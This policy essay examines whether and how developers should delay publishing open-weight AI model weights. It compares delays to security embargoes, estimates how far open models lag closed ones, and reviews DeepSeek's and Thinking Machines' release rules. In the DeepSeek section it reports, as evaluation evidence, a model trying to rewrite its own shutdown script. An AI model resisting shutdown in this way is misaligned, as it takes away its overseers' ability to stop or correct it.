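Evidence of serious misuse is more informative than a lack of it. The host has a strong reason not to publish the weights if it finds that customers are already using the model to break into hospital computer systems despite its safeguards, or if a worst-case test shows that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Thinking Machines says its stages of access do not automatically end in publication, and a model held back today may become safe enough to publish later as defences improve.

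A developer that has promised to release weights by a certain date will find it harder to act on such a discovery, because customers may have made plans around the release. OpenAI gave no new date when it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, and Altman said the company did not yet know how long the tests would take.

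## How much time does a delay buy if others can release a similar model?

A developer can delay releasing its own weights, but it can't stop others from releasing theirs. If a competitor publishes a model with the same abilities two months into a six-month delay, attackers can download that one, and the remaining four months protect nobody. Security researchers run a similar risk whenever they embargo a vulnerability, and two teams have tried to measure it.

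### How often do two people find the same flaw?

If another honest researcher finds a flaw during its embargo, the maker just gets a second report, but if an attacker finds it, the embargo keeps users from learning about a danger they already face. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of programs that pay people to report flaws in two browsers, therefore ties a report's value to the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the maker's own experts could find and patch it.

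Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, went unnoticed for three years before Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined how common such coincidences are, using records of 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, almost all rated high or critical. Of these flaws, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, and in both programs more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

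*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) reports a much lower figure. Ablon, a RAND Corporation researcher, studied 207 exploits from a private research group, and the flaws they used, from 2002 to 2016. The median share of flaws in the group's stock that other people had found and made public was 5.7% for a one-year period and 0.87% for a 90-day period.

The two studies give very different estimates for a ninety-day embargo. Out of 1,000 flaws, somebody else would find about 9 in that time at RAND's rate, 95 at the other study's rate for Chrome and 202 at its rate for Android.

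Much of the difference comes from which flaws the researchers counted. RAND studied flaws found by a private group that stood in for a government's hackers, and those flaws were worth turning into attacks. Herr and colleagues counted serious flaws that anyone had reported to the software's makers, and some of those were probably easier to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, told them that 16.9% of flaws in its most severe tier drew duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

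Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. RAND's doesn't count cases where a second government finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, and Ablon calls the overlap between such groups "a big unknown". Herr and colleagues miss most rediscoveries made after a patch is out, because people then have little reason to report them. They also had to correct their first version, which counted duplicates that Google's testing tools filed automatically. RAND's sample is small, and Herr and colleagues estimate that only about 127 of its flaws have usable dates.

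The higher estimate is probably the better guide to coordinated disclosure, since an embargo normally covers flaws that someone has reported to the software's maker. Both studies predate AI models that can search code cheaply, so the rates for popular software may well be higher now.

### When a rival ends the delay

Even for Android, nearly four in five serious flaws were reported only once. A model's abilities are much less likely to stay unique, because many developers are trying to build the same ones, and open-weight developers have recently matched the leading closed models within a year. A second developer may also publish its weights, while a second researcher who finds a flaw tends to report it privately.

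A delay is useful only until the first of three events: the developer's planned release, somebody else's release of a comparable open-weight model, or a leak or theft of the weights. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the web forum 4chan. If a thief keeps the weights private, the delay ends for only one group of attackers, but the developer may never find out about the theft.

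Suppose that defenders complete half of the remaining work every six months. They finish half in the first six months, half of what is left in the next six, and so on. After *t* days, the share they have finished is

1 − 2<sup>−*t*/182.5</sup>

| Planned delay | Rival release | Days that count | Work finished, if half takes six months | Work finished, if half takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
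| 14 days | None | 14 | 5% | 1% |
| 90 days | None | 90 | 29% | 6% |
| 180 days | None | 180 | 50% | 11% |
| 180 days | Day 60 | 60 | 20% | 4% |

The six-month figure is invented. The three-year column is a rough estimate based on Anthropic's open-source results, in which maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws about seven months after Project Glasswing began. That estimate is too pessimistic because many of the reports were recent.

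Defenders keep making repairs after the weights are released, but attackers can then exploit whatever is still unrepaired. In the six-month version, releasing the weights immediately exposes defenders to the equivalent of 263 days with nothing repaired. A 90-day delay cuts that to 187 days and a 180-day delay to 133, so the percentages in the table also show how much of this exposure each delay prevents.

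A developer rarely knows when a rival will release a similar model, so the formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the rival's release date as random. Suppose a rival takes three months on average and defenders again finish half the remaining work every six months. With a 90-day delay, defenders finish an average of 19% of the work before either model is released. That rises to 24% with a 180-day delay and 26% with an indefinite one. Extending the delay from 90 to 180 days therefore adds only five percentage points, compared with 21 if there were no rival.

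The calculation treats every repair as equally valuable, so it could overestimate or underestimate the protection a delay provides. If the first fifth of the work includes the browsers and operating systems that most people use, 60 days would protect far more than a fifth of users. The dental booking company's repair is more likely to come in the last half of the work.

The formula also assumes that defenders start on the first day. If they spend 45 days signing contracts and finding staff, a rival's release on day 60 leaves them 15 days, enough for about 6% of the work. The amount of work also may not shrink as the formula predicts, because programmers keep writing new code and stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

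Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox that attackers can use a published fix to attack users who haven't installed it yet. Counting a repair as finished once it is written would therefore overstate the results.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

To estimate when a rival might publish, researchers measure the capability lag, which is how many months after the best closed models the best open-weight models reach the same level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry, writing for Epoch AI, measured it for hacking. Epoch AI has also measured it for general ability, as have Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and a forum post with nearly the same title, *How far behind are open models?*

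| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8 to 10 months |
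| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and others needing ten years' experience in security. On these, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The second was a set of simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI describes one with 32 steps and about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these simulations, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

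AISI puts less weight on the network tests because it has few of them and the networks have no staff defending them. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the Mythos level, which would put the lag behind Mythos at 20 weeks.

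Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that day came 64 days before its weights were released on 4 November, so defenders had 64 days to prepare for that level of ability. The gap between open and closed models had grown to 93 days by 3 December, because it increases daily until someone releases a better open model, and nobody had.

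The choice of test can affect the measured lag more than the choice of date. The forum post used 17 benchmarks and found a lag about four months longer on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set. The lag also varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months at working out furniture assembly from photographs.

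The joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 shows why a developer should measure the ability it is worried about. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. But the governments tested whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2% on this test, more than twice Kimi K3's score.

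These scores can't be converted directly into months. But if a developer had been withholding a model as good at exploitation as the American ones, the delay would still have served a purpose after Kimi K3's release, even though the two models might have scored similarly on a general index.

### A delay nobody planned

When a company starts selling hosted access to a new closed model, defenders can use it immediately, while attackers who want a private copy have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. This lag works like a release delay, although nobody has to announce it or keep a promise to wait. AISI calls it "preparation time". It helps only if defenders can use the better model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but those models help outside defenders only if the companies use them on the defenders' behalf.

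Delaying a release gives defenders more time only if the model would otherwise be the first open one at its level. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, with a score of 323 on the index Raschka used. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had already been available for almost four weeks. By this measure, attackers would have lost nothing if Amazon had waited until March, but buyers who wanted an American model would have had to wait longer. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, could have given defenders more time by waiting, because its model was ahead of the other open ones.

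A delay helps less than the first table suggests, because defenders have already used part of the lag between the closed and open models. Suppose an open-weight developer finishes a model 120 days after defenders got hosted access to a closed model of the same ability. If defenders complete half the remaining work every six months, they will have done 37% of the work by then. A 90-day delay raises that to 55%, or to 43% if a rival releases a similar model 30 days into the delay. On the same assumption, defenders had done 39% of the work in the 129 days between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and Z.ai's short delay added between two and three percentage points.

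Rivals can have good reasons to release quickly. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Within three days, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it had stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. If another developer had finished an equally capable model on 17 July and planned a 90-day delay, it would have released the weights on 15 October, but under Moonshot's plan the delay would have stopped being useful after ten days.

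The more rivals a developer has, the less time it can buy by delaying alone. Suppose each rival has a one-in-ten chance of publishing a comparable model in any month. The chance that no rival publishes during a three-month delay is 73% with one rival, but only 21% with five. An agreement among all the leading open-weight developers would remove much of this problem, but each of them could also use the others as an excuse for not waiting.

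Distillation can shorten the lag further. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones, so the developer doesn't have to discover every skill itself. DeepSeek demonstrated this openly in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train smaller models from other companies. One of them, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by large-scale trial and error.

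If a delay includes hosted access, the answers that help defenders also give rivals material to learn from, so opening the model to more people may bring a rival's release closer. To limit copying, the host can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, look for accounts that send questions in bulk, or admit only organisations it has checked. The last option reduces copying most but leaves out small companies like the one that makes the booking program.

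### Preparing during the lag

Some policy researchers regard the lag before others can match a new model as the main opportunity to prepare, whether or not anyone delays a release. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that as training methods improve, the same computing power produces better models, so the biggest spenders usually reach a new ability first. The same improvements then make it cheaper for others to match that ability. If training a model costs $100 million today and methods become three times as efficient each year, it will cost about $11 million in two years, and many more organisations will be able to afford it.

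Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the leading developers should look for dangerous abilities and share what they learn, so that governments can build defences before those abilities spread. The largest companies would then provide early warning, but this works less well if they keep their best models secret or if a smaller developer finds a dangerous use that they missed.

Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), divide the preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and remedying the damage. For the dental clinics, the threat of prosecution might deter some thieves, a patch would stop others, and a plan for warning patients would limit the harm from a successful break-in. Planning the warnings doesn't depend on finding the flaw, so the clinics could begin before anyone gave the booking company access to a new model.

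Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a leading model first gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to stop AI abilities from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls, and that governments should use the buffer to make society more resilient. A release delay fits this approach if it lengthens the buffer and somebody uses that time to build resilience. The buffer may still be too short. Clinton's estimate of the time needed to repair software is much longer than any of the lags measured in 2026, and a new vaccine would take even longer.

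In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months, and he expects the gap to last. He is thinking mainly of AI systems that might act against humans. He argues that if developers have learned to make their closed models safe but the open ones are still dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people, help them prepare and work out a strategy.

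Alexander is less interested in using the time to prevent misuse by criminals. He thinks the public resists paying to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly once one begins, so campaigning early for limits on open weights would use up goodwill and fail. He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage before governments step in, but doubts they would let it get much worse. He thinks the same would happen with biological attacks, because AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and the first small attack would bring a ban. He concedes that such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so the small attack might never come.

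His prediction about public reactions also weakens his case for the six months. If people won't prepare for hacking until somebody gets hurt, they may not act when a closed model shows how dangerous an open one could be. The late reaction he expects would also be less effective against open weights than against most products, because a ban could stop the next release but not remove the copies people already had.

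## Should a delay end on a fixed date or when evidence allows?

A developer that delays releasing model weights can commit to a fixed date or state the conditions that must be met first. Project Zero chose fixed dates so that software makers could not bargain for more time. When one of its deadlines passes, the public learns about a single flaw that a patch can still fix, but a developer that publishes weights on a fixed date releases a working tool that it cannot take back.

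### What each ending risks

Defenders and customers can plan around a fixed date, and anyone can check whether the developer met it. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights three days early, although a week before that 98% of the findings in its own ledger were still under embargo. Defenders knew from Z.ai's date when to expect the weights, but the date did not depend on whether the defenders were ready.

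Tying release to a condition can make the developer wait for repairs, but the wait may last years. Suppose a developer promises to publish the weights once defenders have finished 80% of the repairs. If defenders complete half of the remaining repairs every six months, they will reach 80% in about 14 months. If they complete half of the remaining repairs every three years, which is roughly the pace in Anthropic's open-source results, they will need seven years. A fixed 90-day delay would end long before defenders reached 80% in either case.

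Rivals would probably publish a similar model long before defenders reached 80%. A developer that sets such a condition has in practice decided not to publish while its model is still among the best, and would be more honest to say so.

The developer usually decides whether its own condition for release has been met, and its commercial interests can bias that decision toward either release or further delay. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether a delay is motivated by caution or marketing.

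A fixed date and a condition also differ in who has to make a case. Under a fixed date, the developer publishes unless somebody gives it a good reason to wait, whereas under a condition the weights stay private until somebody shows that publishing them is safe enough. This matters a great deal when the evidence is poor. In November 2019, the lack of strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2 was enough for OpenAI to publish the full model, because it needed a reason to keep waiting and had none. The same lack of evidence would not have justified publication under a rule that required proof of safety.

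Weights cannot be withdrawn once they are published, which is a good argument for requiring evidence of safety before release when worst-case tests find a serious danger. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary model, because each month of unnecessary delay harms the researchers and hospitals that need the weights.

### Stages without stated criteria

In July 2026 Thinking Machines favored conditions over a fixed date. It proposes to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. A release might start with hosted access for a limited group, widen to monitored access for the public, and eventually reach open weights. The company compares this process to responsible disclosure, but the process can stop at any stage, so it has no deadline like Project Zero's.

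Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how much uncertainty should count against moving. Nor has it decided which changes in a model's abilities or accessibility should halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping. Until then, outsiders cannot check whether a stage ended for the right reason.

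The company does accept that the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons from one model to still be relevant when the next one arrives. That is a reason to give each stage at least a review date.

In Thinking Machines' evaluations, Inkling was level with existing open models, so it was a weak test of this approach. The company expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

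### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has written down more of its release conditions. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company now approves hosted access and open weights separately, so a model approved for its website may not be approved for download.

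The filters on DeepSeek's servers are not part of the weights, so the company will test the model without those filters before publishing any weights. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

This test may still understate the danger, because switching off the filters does not remove the model's trained refusals. The worst-case tests by Thinking Machines and OpenAI removed those refusals too.

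DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. It sets a level for each one separately instead of using an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre general scores could therefore still face the strictest rules for cyberattacks. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones.

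| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards and the approval of its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, and the committee's approval |

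A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The red-line analysis estimates how much risk remains after safeguards and how close that risk is to the line.

For L2, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists three further requirements. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and give priority to those that keep working after release, which favours measures such as cleaning the training data over filters on a server. It must complete the test without filters and consider releasing the model in phases. The ethics committee must then give its explicit approval. Because DeepSeek only has to consider phases, it could release an L2 model for download without them.

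DeepSeek keeps the weights of an L3 model private unless the analysis finds a margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and it records that margin internally. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analysis. Two careful experts could therefore disagree about whether an L3 model's margin was wide enough, without the public learning why one of them prevailed.

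If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). None of the three levels depends on a date, so a pause could last indefinitely.

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who manage its release. This should make it harder for a product manager to rush a test, but the permanent members all still work for the company that wants to release the model.

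刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep their self-imposed safety rules when those rules conflict with commercial interests. As an example of a company accepting a commercial disadvantage for safety, the article reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. DeepSeek's rules were two days old on 5 December, so it is too early to say what the company will do when they conflict with its commercial interests.

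### How a rival can lower a model's level

Because DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, a model can drop to a lower level without changing. The invented scores below show what would happen to a DeepSeek model that solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks if the company reassessed it after each event.

| Date | Event | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Level of the DeepSeek model |
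|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | DeepSeek finishes the model | 50 | 58 | L3 |
| 1 April | Another company starts selling access to a better closed model | 50 | 75 | L2 |
| 1 May | A rival publishes the weights of a better open model | 62 | 75 | L1 |

In two months the model moves from the strictest level to the most lenient, and DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis to publish it. The dental booking program could still lack the same check it lacked on 1 March.

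The May change is reasonable because once attackers can download the rival's model, DeepSeek protects very few people by withholding a weaker one. The April change is harder to justify. Defenders can now buy access to a stronger closed model, but on 1 April they have not yet repaired anything with it.

Another strength of the L1 rule is that a release cannot raise the highest level of ability that attackers can download, because the model has to be weaker than the best open one. Thinking Machines' standard for Inkling, that a release should not add material risk, leaves more room for small increases that add up over several releases.

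But a weaker model can still increase misuse if it is easier to get or cheaper to run. By early September, people had downloaded the small version of GLM-5.3 almost five times as often as the full one. A developer that looks only at the highest score would miss the danger from a slightly weaker model that runs on an ordinary laptop.

The comparison becomes more troubling as more developers adopt it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models in June. If six of them follow DeepSeek's rule and the seventh releases its models without restriction, the seventh's releases can lower the relative level of every other developer's models.

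Comparing a model with existing open-weight models can help decide how strongly to protect its weights from theft, but it does not show whether hospitals have repaired their systems. *Safety Security Framework* (2025) requires strong protection against the theft of unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market. Thieves gain little by stealing a model less capable than one they can download for free.

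DeepSeek could keep the comparison and correct its main fault by repeating the red-line analysis before publishing the weights of any model it has ever placed in L2 or L3, even if a rival's release has since moved that model to L1. According to 程, DeepSeek already plans to record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, so it would have some of the information it needs.

### Openness in proportion to safety

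*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes levels of access that depend on demonstrated safety rather than on what rivals have published. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only researchers with verified credentials download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers similarly. Other users could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without obtaining its weights.

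One proposal is for government AI safety institutes to take the lead in setting the thresholds and test methods. The developer could present its evidence in a safety case, which states exactly what it believes to be safe and explains how the evidence supports that claim. For a release delay, the claim might be that a fine-tuned copy of the model cannot break into a fully updated hospital network. An outsider can challenge that claim more easily than a general assurance that the company has been careful.

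Restricted downloads are the weakest part of the plan. A medical database can cut off a university that leaks patient records, but if one approved researcher leaks a model's weights, anyone can get them. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way within about a week of its release in 2023. Sandboxes avoid the problem, but they don't help users who have to work offline.

Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough to open, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They see this as a natural consequence of a strict policy, and possibly the safest course. This outcome would be easier to accept if someone other than the developer set the threshold, because a company that sets its own could present an ordinary business decision to sell a closed model as a safety measure.

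Common thresholds would also address the problem of the seventh developer. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can now judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a comparable one.

### Promises to open older models

Elon Musk's company xAI has followed a simpler pattern, publishing an old model after a newer one has replaced it. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and Musk said that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months" (quoted in Outlook Business, *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*). Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reported this as "within the next six months", a firmer commitment than Musk made.

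TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that Musk replied "Yes" in February 2026 when a user on X asked whether xAI would open-source Grok 3. About a year after the original promise, xAI had still not published the model, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. Musk had given an approximate date and no conditions, so users could complain that he was late but had no stated reason for the delay to examine.

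Waiting for a newer model before publishing an old one has some value for safety. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by three to ten months, so a closed model that is well over a year old will usually be weaker than something people can already download. Publishing it then gives little to attackers or defenders, and researchers who want to study the company's methods gain the most. Waiting offers no protection if a company replaces its models every few months, because the old one may still be better than any open model.

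A written safety policy may not help outsiders much either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit the company to doing so.

### What a release-delay rule could borrow

A developer could combine the two approaches by setting a date to decide on publication, rather than a date to publish. On that day it would publish the weights, extend the delay for a stated reason, or announce that it will keep the model closed. Defenders would have a date to work towards, and the developer could not let a temporary delay become permanent without explaining why.

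The easiest disclosure practice to copy is a public notice that the deadline period has started, like those Project Zero now posts. A developer could announce when the delay began, which of the model's abilities it is worried about, who has access and when it will decide about release. DeepSeek's plan to explain each release in the model card is useful, but defenders would see the explanation only when the model came out. Anyone can check whether a developer has posted a notice, and a site such as Hugging Face could refuse to host the weights of very capable models without one. Developers could then use another site, so the requirement would work better on companies that care about their reputation.

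Defenders could send findings to a named coordinator and ask it for help. Anthropic does much of this work for its own models, and its shortage of reviewers shows how large the job is. The 2024 proposal on dual-use capabilities would give a similar task to a government office. The coordinator's funder could require it to answer reports within a set time, but neither could make a clinic install a patch without legal authority.

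A maximum term is harder to apply to model weights, because no outsider can publish them if the developer lets the date pass. The developer could give a copy to a trustee with instructions to publish it on a set date. That would make the promise credible, but it would also give thieves a second target and could force a release just after someone discovers a new danger. It seems better to require the developer to decide by the deadline whether to release the weights, and to explain the decision publicly. Customers could write that duty into their contracts, and a regulator could enforce it if legislators made it law.

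The grounds for an extension need to be narrow enough for outsiders to check. Suppose a developer plans to decide on day 120, but the maintainer of the image library in the dental booking program expects to release a fix on day 130. An extension to day 160 would give the clinics a month to install it. The developer should name the repair, or describe it in general terms if the flaw is still secret, and say when it expects the repair to be finished. Saying only that it needs more time for safety would not be enough. Project Zero rarely makes exceptions, but its deadlines mostly concern one product and one maker. A developer waiting for thousands of repairs would need extensions far more often, so it should at least limit how many it can grant itself.

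Evidence of misuse calls for opposite responses in the two fields. If attackers are already using a software flaw, Project Zero publishes sooner. If criminals are misusing a hosted model, the developer should close their accounts and postpone releasing the weights, because publication would let them continue in private. The software rule fits better if attackers have stolen the weights, because defenders then need to know immediately. The developer should also give defenders wider hosted access, even if it does not publish the model. The developer can take these steps itself, and a cloud company that also sells access to the model can block accounts on its own service.

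Finally, the developer could publish an account of what defenders repaired. Anthropic's dashboard and ledger are a start. A useful account would separate the flaws the developer reported from those that software makers patched, estimate how many users had installed the patches, and list unfinished work. Software maintainers can contradict false figures about their own projects, as Daniel Stenberg's count for curl shows. For biology, the account might cover which companies had updated their DNA screening. Big companies would have to agree to report totals for the repairs they make in private.

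### Who could make developers comply?

Governments have more power over a release than customers or websites do, but they have not used it to enforce a common rule. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The developer chooses the release date and the 30 days are counted back from it, whereas Project Zero's 90 days start when it reports a flaw. A month is too short for most of the repairs that government tests could show are needed.

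The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore risk government action without a public standard for when a delay may end.

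Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* points out that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. The government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which suggests that officials did not consider the risk from those models unacceptable. If they changed their minds, they could make a voluntary policy like DeepSeek's mandatory for all seven developers in the *Red Lines* count, including one that would otherwise publish first.

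The EU AI Act covers open and closed models, and a voluntary code published in July 2025 advises developers to take basic safety measures before releasing either kind. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the EU AI Office, which was forming a network of evaluators mainly to enforce the Act, could also develop tests for open-weight models. They want safety institutes in different countries to agree on common standards, since people can download a model in places that had no say in its release. An agreed test would give developers a condition they had not written themselves, but somebody would still have to decide how long a developer may wait for the result.
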